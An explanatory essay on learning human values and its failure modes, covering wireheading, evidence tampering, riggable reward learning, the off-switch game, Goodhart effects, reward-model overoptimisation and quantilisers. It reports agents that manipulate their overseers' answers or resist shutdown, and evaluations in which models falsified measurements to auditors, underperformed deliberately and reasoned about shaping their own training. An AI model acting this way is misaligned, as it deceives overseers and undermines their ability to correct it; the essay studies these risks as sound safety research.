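Suppose the owner rates "spend Sunday with my father" at 6, above her other options. She then notices that they could cook together or watch television, and that without further thought they would be equally likely to do either. She thinks that if she reflects, there is a 50% chance she will rate both at 6 and a 50% chance she will rate one at 9 and the other at 3. In the second case she can choose the activity she rates at 9, so reflection raises her expected result from 6 to 7.5.

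In general, let u₁ and u₂ be her later ratings of the two versions, and q the probability of the first version given the original action A. Then

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂] = U(A)

The inequality holds because the larger of two different numbers always exceeds a weighted average of them. The theorem needs these conditions:

- Her present rating of the action equals the rating she expects to give it, on average, after reflection.
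- She thinks the two versions may differ in value, and she is certain that each has some probability of being the one she would carry out.
- Reflection costs nothing.

If each round of reflection brings a fixed loss, and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the loss. With expected gains of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2 and a loss of 0.5 per round, she should reflect twice.

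Refinement can also remove a conflict without settling how to trade one value against another. Someone may have to choose between telling a friend a painful truth and staying silent, which is kinder but less honest. She might then think of a way to tell the truth that is both kinder and more honest than silence. London and Mohseni prove that this has a nonzero probability if her uncertainty allows for it, but the probability may be small. The same can happen between people, as in their example of an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

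The advice to "refine, then maximize" keeps expected utility as the goal but delays maximising it. The gain comes from choosing among more specific options, not from discovering truer values. The owner's calculation would be the same even if her later ratings were arbitrary, as long as she accepted them as the measure of success and did not expect them to be higher or lower on average. The theorem therefore supports building a machine that helps people examine their options, but it gives no reason to think that their reflection approaches a single utility function.

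### Learning without a final standard

Abram Demski has proposed a research programme that does not rely on any such endpoint. He compares learning values to learning a language. Children learn correct English from speakers who make mistakes and cannot state all the rules. Grammar books, recorded speech and speakers' own judgements are good evidence of correct usage, but none defines it. Demski calls this kind of learning "learning normativity".

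In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski explains why uncertainty about utility is not enough. Designers cannot write down a perfect rule for learning a utility function, just as they cannot write down the function itself. If they let the agent learn that rule, they need another rule for how it does so. Demski wants the agent to learn at all these levels together and to apply what it learns at one level to the others, since people can give explicit feedback on only a few.

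No feedback would be final. If the owner praises the robot's dinners and then admits that she is always polite about food, the robot should reinterpret all her earlier praise. If her sister later says that the owner exaggerates her own politeness, the robot should reconsider the admission too. Dewey's value learner could make these revisions only if its designers' rule of evidence already covered such remarks, whereas Demski wants people to be able to correct the rule itself.

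He also wants them to be able to criticise how the agent thinks. The owner could tell the robot to stop planning how to get compliments from her, without having to describe which outcomes would be bad. The part of the robot that applies this criticism must be open to criticism too, or nobody could correct a mistake there.

Nobody has yet built such a system. Demski's first mathematical sketch fails one of his own requirements, because its designers must fix in advance how each piece of feedback changes the system. A reviewer doubted that people can give good feedback about learning itself, since when thinking abstractly they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. The reviewer also suggested that a merely adequate way of interpreting feedback might be enough. Demski's kind of agent could still calculate expected utilities, but it would treat both the utility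 function and the method of learning it as provisional, so maximising expected human utility would no longer define its goal.

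## What if the agent can influence the evidence about utility?

An agent that keeps learning from people while it acts can affect what they tell it. Armstrong notes that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, use leading questions, or bribe them. A maximising agent has a reason to do this if some answers would make its goal easier to reach. This is evidence tampering, and a remedy for tampering with the agent's own code does not prevent it.

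### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) starts with programmers who press a button whenever AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, does something they like. AIXI does best by taking control of the button. The programmers could instead build the button into the agent, as a box that watches events and issues rewards. The box could also punish attempts to modify it, but an agent that aims for high output from the box still gains by defeating the box's defences.

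A different design, Dewey's observation-utility maximiser, removes the motive. The agent uses the box as it is now to rate the expected outcome of each plan, and chooses the plan with the highest rating. The current box does not rate a future highly just because somebody has altered the box to give higher ratings. This design solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading.

The hard problem arises when designers have no finished utility function to give the agent, so it has to learn one from people. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent trying to satisfy people could give it to them to make its job easier, without having to modify its own code.

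Suppose the household robot is planning its owner's garden. It gives a probability of 0.9 to her wanting vegetables and 0.1 to her wanting a lawn. Vegetables are hard to grow, so the best it can achieve is worth 4 if she wants them. A lawn is easy and is worth 10 if she wants one. Either is worth nothing if she wants the other. The robot can ask her a neutral question, or it can praise lawns for a week first, after which it expects her to say "lawn" with probability 0.8. Its designers told it to treat her answer as final. The scores are:

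Plant vegetables without asking: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

Ask a neutral question: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

Praise lawns, then ask: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8

The robot praises lawns, although she probably wanted vegetables. Judging plans by its current rule of evidence does not stop the robot from doing this, because that rule produces the score of 8.8 without being changed.

A better observation model would help. If the robot knows that a week of praise makes her say "lawn" 80% of the time whatever she wants, her answer is no evidence of what she wants. The probability that she wants a lawn stays at 0.1, and the plan scores only 3.6. But a better model doesn't solve the problem if the praise changes what she wants, as the drug would. The robot could then be right that she now wants a lawn. Its designers have to decide whether her utility depends on what she wanted before or on what she wants now,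 and they can't settle that by observing her more closely.

Exact definitions of utility can have the same problem. Demski imagines an AI that aims at whatever an idealised society would decide after long deliberation, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. That society might simulate the real world to understand its task, and the simulation would contain a copy of the AI. If the copy could escape and take over the deliberation, it could replace the society's decision with one that is easy to satisfy. Demski suggests that the AI should ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its utility function, and count only their effects on the world.

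### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong turned a similar idea into an equation. Looking in the fridge may raise or lower your probability that there is milk, but you cannot expect beforehand that looking will raise it on average. Armstrong asks for the same in beliefs about utility. For every utility function u and every action a,

E[P(u) after a] = P(u) now

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. The neutral question about the garden satisfies it, because the expected probability of the lawn function afterwards is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Praising lawns first raises the expected probability to 0.8, which the equation rules out.

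The equation also stops an agent from avoiding answers. Armstrong's agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Suppose it has worked out that its programmers would say "cake", but its designers' rule leaves the probabilities at 0.5 until it hears the answer. Asking scores 1, while causing three deaths without asking scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent avoids hearing an answer it can already predict. If the equation held, its probabilities would already reflect that answer.

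Armstrong found that an agent can satisfy the equation and still have a reason to avoid learning about its values. Suppose the agent will be able to make either three of the easy option or one of the hard option, but does not yet know whether cake or death will be easy. A reliable source offers to tell it that the good option is whichever is hard. By symmetry, cake and death each keep a probability of 0.5, so the equation holds. But the agent's expected score would fall from 1.5 to 1, so it refuses to listen. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on any fact, such as "death is easy". Such an agent would have no reason to seek or avoid changes in its values, apart from the usual benefit of better information. He admits that it isn't clear how to build one, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

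He also describes a cruder design, in which an agent maximises u until an authorised signal switches it to v. On switching, it receives a constant that cancels any expected gain or loss:

new utility = v − E(v if it switches) + E(u if it does not switch)

If the agent expects 5 from continuing with u and 8 from switching to v, it gets v − 8 + 5 after the switch, which averages 5. If it expects 2 from v, it gets v − 2 + 5, which also averages 5. Armstrong proves that the agent gains nothing by causing, preventing or steering the switch. However, it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now, and it has no motive to protect the mechanism that updates its values.

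### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter have the agent check each action against its own beliefs. Their value reinforcement learning, which treats rewards as evidence about utility, again uses B for the agent's forecasts and C for its beliefs about which utility function is right. The agent may take an action only if, for every state s that could result and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

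The right-hand side is the total probability of the utility functions that assign r to s. So the agent must expect the same signal that it would expect from an accurate sensor.

In the paper's example, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. The agent treats this report as evidence that rules out the first function, so the plan scores 1. The constraint forbids the plan because the agent would be certain to see a reward of 1, but C gives that reward a probability of only 1/3. Losing with an honest sensor scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

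Everitt and Hutter prove that for every permitted action the score reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The reward no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent has nothing to gain by manipulating it. The designers do not need to list the actions that count as tampering. In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward agent always chose a state with a sensor stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with accurate sensors.

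The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that at least one action is permitted, and that B and C agree whenever the sensor is accurate. To argue that the agent will also learn the true utility function, Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors go wrong only if the agent deliberately corrupts them.

The requirement that B and C agree is strict. If the robot overhears its owner planning a vegetable patch, it can predict her answer with certainty. If the designers' rule for C ignores overheard remarks, C would stay at 0.9 and the constraint would forbid even the neutral question. Everitt and Hutter sketch a way to calculate C from B using a few states known to be honest, but leave a robust method as an open question.

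### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways of protecting the learning process. A process is unriggable if the reward function it learns is, on average, the same whatever policy the agent follows. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, so that the agent can only discover it.

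They illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which career is right and adopts the answer. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 if medicine is.

| What the child believes | The learning process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child decides the answer by choosing whom to ask |
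| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Asking either gives even odds, but if they would disagree, the choice of parent decides |
| Both will say "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | The answer is the same whoever the child asks |

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that gives it the opposite goal but leaves it on the same side. Whether or not it presses the switch, it is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's loophole also changes the probabilities given a particular fact while leaving the overall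 probabilities fixed.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process gives the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one. But the uninfluenceable process may be one nobody would have chosen. For example, in the second row of the table, in the world where both parents say "banker", the child's reward can be one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

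Riggable processes can make an agent act against every goal it might have. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child in the first row still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce a guaranteed loss of this kind if its reward functions are suitably relabelled. In one of their simulations, an agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided them and went straight to the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the correct reward function.

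Their remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent's interference. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. If they specify the reward that someone would have written had they never switched the agent on, it can still forge a note, but the forgery is not evidence of what that person would have written. Using this counterfactual reward makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In the simulation, an agent that used what the mother would have said went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

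A robot designed this way would gain nothing by praising lawns. But if its owner sensibly decided, after a summer with the robot's vegetables, that she would rather have a lawn, her new opinion would not count, because she would not have formed it without the robot. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to get a great deal right in advance.

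### Complete feedback

Demski would keep the process open to correction and let people give more kinds of feedback, because rewards alone cannot rule out the hypothesis that "good" means "whatever people will reward". His proposal, "complete feedback", uses a logical inductor, the market in which traders bet on sentences. The trainer can add any trader to this market, such as one that could bet directly against the unwanted hypothesis, or one that could cancel another trader's influence by working out its trades and making the opposite ones.

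The agent would accept all the feedback it has already received but would not automatically trust feedback it expects to receive. Trainers would teach it which feedback is legitimate, and in particular not to trust answers it would get by manipulating people. The owner could tell the robot to disregard anything she says after it has spent a week praising lawns. The robot would then have no reason to start praising them.

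Demski thinks complete feedback is necessary for safety but far from sufficient, and agrees that the idea needs a proper mathematical account. A hypothesis that starts with enough weight could still lead the agent to manipulate its trainers into reinforcing that hypothesis, so the trainers must notice such hypotheses and bet against them. "Manipulation" is also an informal concept, and the agent could misunderstand it in a new case as easily as it could misunderstand "friend".

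Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that logical induction concerns beliefs, while accepting correction concerns desires. Demski replied that a logically uncertain variable can represent desires. Byrnes thought such a variable represents only an expectation, which a larger system may then act to fulfil. A person who expects to stand up and therefore does has predicted correctly, but so has one who expects to stay seated and does, so something else has to choose between these predictions. Demski compared this to a program that learns to solve mazes, which estimates future reward and also uses those estimates to decide where to go.

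Byrnes's other, more practical objection is that a learning process that constantly corrects a system's beliefs may circumvent trainers' efforts to push those beliefs the other way. Trainers would face this problem if they tried to keep an AI ignorant about biological weapons while it learned about everything else. Byrnes did not object to feedback that only chooses between predictions that would each come true if the system made them.

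This second objection is weaker for utility symbols. If no proof or observation will ever settle whether waking the owner is worth more than 1/2, a trader inserted to change the price of that claim is not working against the market's other evidence. The objection applies fully when trainers want the agent to ignore a fact, for instance that praising lawns works.

### Why an uncertain agent might let people switch it off

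People could also stop a manipulative agent by switching it off, if it let them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot whose goal is to maximise a person's utility would let her do this. The robot can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 to the owner if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and she knows which it is. Switching off is worth 0.

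| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good waits for the human, because she will stop the plan only if it is bad. A robot that is confident in its plan gains almost nothing by waiting, so it acts without her if she makes occasional mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a car that is driving a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. Designers could make a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful.

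A robot with other sources of information might do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needs and then deciding for itself. Researchers at MIRI call the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as their reply to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, which favours agents that are uncertain about human preferences. The argument runs as follows:

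1. An agent that is unsure of its goal can learn about it by watching people, and it can watch them without letting them switch it off.
2. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over whatever uncertainty remains. From then on, it acts as if it had a fixed utility function.
3. If its designers' rule of evidence was wrong, that function may be wrong too, and the agent has the usual reasons to protect it.
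4. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off from the start.

Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would consult people about the colour, but it would not let them stop it from making paperclips. Uncertainty makes an agent defer only on questions that its pool of utility functions leaves open. If the pool and the rule of evidence are good, the agent will end up with the right goal and people will seldom need the off switch. They need it most when the pool or the rule is bad, but the agent then has the least reason to let them use it.

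*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore calls for uncertainty combined with preferences that leave some options unranked and utilities in which some considerations outrank any amount of others. It treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, with a utility that does not depend on the task. The agent should neither block the command nor trigger it, and should otherwise do its job well.

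### Do trained systems aim at reward?

Dewey wrote that reinforcement learners act, by definition, to maximise the rewards they expect. A critic replied that reward is a tool for shaping a network, strengthening whatever computations led to it, and that these need not include any desire for reward. On this view, a system that came to value diamonds before it knew about its training might go on valuing them, and might even switch off further learning to protect that goal.

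Demski agrees that the argument from definition fails. He worries that training cannot penalise a system for aiming at the feedback itself, because such a system does at least as well in training as one with the intended goal. The critic thinks the order in which a system learns things could keep it from aiming at the feedback, since it might acquire good values before it understands the feedback. Demski doubts, with low confidence, that the order matters much in large networks. This dispute is about what training produces, so it does not affect the calculation about the garden, which applies to an agent explicitly programmed to maximise the expected utility that its rule of evidence implies.

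Recent tests show that trained models sometimes falsify evidence to achieve a goal. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 2025 GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations. It also sometimes deliberately did badly in evaluations so that nobody would remove its capabilities, though it was deceptive less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. The goals that the testers gave it in its instructions had a large effect on this behaviour, so the tests are weaker evidence of which goals training gives a model.

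Models also reason about how people will assess them. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning for capabilities, models reasoned so elaborately about a test's purpose that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model can correctly recognise a test of alignment and still wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. Such reasoning weakens the suggestion that trained systems will know too little about reward to aim at it, although a model can think about reward without making it its goal.

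Højmark and Newman (October 2026) reported behaviour closer to the hard problem in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading transcripts of standard tests, the two Apollo researchers noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might affect later versions of itself. For example, it reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely. Nobody had tried to elicit this, and the test environments did not mention training. OpenAI describes similar reasoning by an internal model during reinforcement learning. That model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes considered the effect and went ahead anyway. It also sometimes asked for its outputs to be left out of training, or for a negative reward.

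Both models considered how their own conduct would affect the values that training produces, though neither is a value learner with an explicit pool of utility functions. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training and keep those goals. Højmark and Newman guess that this habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. They urge developers to look for it throughout training, because it may already have affected what a model learned by the time training ends.

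## What does maximising do to errors in the learned utility?

An agent's estimates of utility can mislead it even if it never tampers with the evidence. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the action with the highest estimate is more likely to be one the agent has overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased.

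### The optimiser's curse

Their simplest case, which the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options, each worth exactly 0. Each estimate has a random error drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate and believes that estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

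Suppose an agent has 100 actions whose true utilities are independent standard normal draws, and each estimate is the true utility plus an independent standard normal error. The variances add to 2, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. True utility and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of the highest estimate. The action with the highest estimate therefore has an expected true utility of only about 1.8.

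The agent can correct for this by shrinking its estimates towards the average. If the true utilities have mean m and variance V, and the errors have mean 0 and variance E, then with normal distributions

expected true utility = m + (estimate − m) × V / (V + E)

Here m is 0 and both variances are 1, so the agent halves every estimate. It expects about 1.8 from the best-looking action, which is what it gets on average. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian corrections of this kind and describe them as "disciplined skepticism".

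In this example, shrinking the estimates leaves their order unchanged, so the agent makes the same choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. But the correction can change the decision if some estimates are less reliable than others. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.8.

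A value learner with the right prior and observation model makes this correction automatically, because its expectations already allow for unreliable evidence. On average, the true utility of the action it chooses matches what it expected, however many actions it searches. The correction can fail if the prior or observation model is wrong. Suppose the designers assume an error variance of 1 when it is really 9. The highest of 100 estimates then averages 7.9. The agent halves it and expects 4.0, but the true utility averages only 0.8. Because the agent never observes utility directly, it may keep making this mistake.

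### Errors with heavy tails

In these examples the agent still gains by searching more. The expected true utility of the best-looking action rises from 1.8 with 100 actions to 3.4 with a million. This gain depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Further search can be useless if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

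Suppose an action's estimated utility is 10, the sum of its true utility and an error. If both are standard normal, they are most likely 5 each. Now suppose utility is still standard normal, but the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x². A true utility of 0 with an error of 10 is then over 30,000 times as likely as 5 each. The expected true utility is only about 0.3, and for an estimate of 100 it falls to about 0.03. An agent that knew this error distribution would distrust its highest estimates, while one that assumed standard normal errors would expect a true utility of 50 from the estimate of 100.

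Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the minimum estimated utility required of an action rises, the expected true utility of the actions that qualify falls back to the average for all actions. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, their expected true utility instead grows without limit, provided true utility has no upper bound.

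Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to diverge from what it measures once somebody optimises it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the relation between the error and the goal also matters. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the true goal is poorly met, so selecting for high scores on the measure tends to select bad outcomes.

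Designers could cap utility, as with the utility symbols that lie between 0 and 1. A cap rules out unlimited errors, but the maximiser can still choose a worthless action if its learned utility is close to the cap.

### Leaving out something people value

A learned utility function can err systematically by omitting something people care about, and the agent will then sacrifice it for any gain elsewhere. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing, and true utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The figures below illustrate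 what can happen if the system starts with high diversity and wellbeing.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Sum the system maximises | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first, so the system would look successful in an early test. True utility then falls below its starting level as the system takes resources from whatever its goal leaves out.

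Uncertainty helps, but only in proportion to the probability the agent assigns to the right function. A value learner that assigned probability 0.1 to the full sum and 0.9 to the incomplete one would keep diversity and wellbeing at about 0.7 each, for a true utility of 15.5. If it assigned probability 0.5 to the full sum, it would achieve 19.

The loss in this example is limited because diversity and wellbeing cannot fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, there must be no way to keep true utility above a fixed level while pushing any one attribute to an extreme, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. They show that people can avoid the loss in their model by revising the goal at regular intervals. This requires people to notice what is going wrong and the system to accept the revision.

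Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, link the danger to competence. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will do catastrophically badly unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The proof assumes that almost all outcomes are close to worthless compared with the present, which is plausible for arbitrary rearrangements of the world but harder to establish for a narrow task.

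### Over-optimising a reward model

The closest working example of a learned utility function is the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fit it to people's comparisons of answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to write answers that get high scores from the reward model, often with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

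Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

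They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. To measure how far the resulting behaviour had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P_new(x) × log(P_new(x) / P_old(x))

The sum runs over possible answers x. Identical behaviour has a KL divergence of 0, and for best-of-n the figure is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

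Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted for each method. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. They chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

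The fall shows that the errors were unlike those in the example with 100 actions, where the true utility of the chosen action keeps rising with its estimate. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. The experiment leaves out mistakes in human labels, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

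Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the results. Dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall when developers trained language models directly on comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured more exactly what additional data can achieve. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the same form fitted all three proxy sizes.

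Their explanation resembles the example with 100 actions. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws and prove that the gain over the original language model is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. Larger reward models may still help, but nothing in these results suggests that size removes the diminishing returns.

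Developers can also use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Aouad and colleagues did not test ensembles, but they cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. In one of the cited papers, from 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles do not eliminate it. One reason may be that the models share errors, which averaging does not remove. In the example of the 100 actions, averaging four estimates with independent errors raises the expected true utility of the chosen action from 1.8 to 2.2. If the estimates share half of their error variance, perhaps because they come from the same comparisons, it rises only to 2.0, and even an unlimited number of estimates would hardly raise it further.

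Developers can also base the reward on written principles, sometimes called a constitution. This can bring in values that the comparisons missed, but the developers are still maximising a learned score. Marklund and colleagues include such rewards in their argument, but their proof is about an idealised agent and does not measure how much written principles help in practice.

### Quantilisers

Designers could instead limit the maximising. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designers choose a distribution over actions they trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely she is to take them. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

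A quantiliser with q = 0.1 draws from a tenth of the trusted distribution, so it takes any action at most ten times as often as the distribution does. Its expected damage is therefore at most ten times as high, however much damage each action does and however wrong the utility function is about it. Suppose one in 10,000 actions drawn from the trusted distribution causes damage of 1,000 and the rest cause none, so the expected damage is 0.1. The quantiliser's expected damage is then at most 1 with q = 0.1, and at most 10 with q = 0.01. A maximiser has no such limit, because it might choose the damaging action every time.

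*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out a lower bound on a quantiliser's average true utility. If the learned utility function never underrates an action, and overrates trusted actions by at most k on average, then the quantiliser's average true utility is at least its average learned utility minus k/q. The table shows the result when k is 0.1 and the learned utilities of trusted actions have a standard normal distribution.

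| Fraction q | Average learned utility | Most the hidden costs can average | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.33 |

Under these assumptions, no other strategy has a better guarantee than a quantiliser with a suitable q. But the agent passes up the best actions even when its utility function is right about them, and it can never take an action outside the trusted distribution. In the example with 100 actions, picking at random from the ten highest estimates gives an expected true utility of about 1.2 instead of 1.8.

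The guarantee fails if trusted actions also have large hidden benefits. These benefits may offset hidden harms in the trusted distribution, and the quantiliser could keep the harmful actions while dropping the beneficial ones. Carey shows that imitation is then the only strategy with any guarantee. MIRI acknowledges that repeated decisions are also a problem. An agent that uses q = 0.1 for ten decisions in a row can make a disastrous sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution.

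Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forwards but rewarded it for leaning forwards, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers beat the reinforcement learner on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

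A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that best-of-n sampling is almost as good as quantilizing and simpler to build. It picks any answer at most n times as often as the original language model would, so it has a similar bound on expected harm. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves is compatible with this, because at n = 1,000 the bound allows a thousand times the original model's expected harm.

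### Recursive quantilisation

A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution and a utility function good enough to rank its actions, and designers may be unable to supply either. Demski proposed having the system improve both. In the version that *Recursive Quantilizers II* describes, people provide a first distribution over question-answering systems and a first way of scoring them. The procedure then runs as follows:

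1. Quantilise to get a new distribution of question-answering systems.
2. Draw two systems from it. Ask one for a better way of scoring systems and the other for a safer distribution to draw from.
3. Quantilise again with their answers, and repeat until another round changes nothing.

The first round always takes people's feedback literally, while later systems can reinterpret it in more sophisticated ways. But repeating the process weakens the guarantee. If the trusted distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, one round of quantilising raises it to at most c/q. With c at one in a million and q at 0.01, that is one in 10,000. If each round multiplied the risk equally, the bound would reach one in 100 after the second round and certainty after the third.

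Demski hopes that recognition of catastrophes might improve with each round, so that the added risks shrink fast enough for their total to stay small, but he does not know how to show this. He also worries that one badly chosen scoring function could corrupt every later round, and he came to suspect that quantilisers are the wrong starting point for his programme.

### Penalties for leaving known behaviour

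Developers more often subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the language model maximises

average reward − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model should be most accurate for answers like those the language model already gives, so the penalty discourages answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge.

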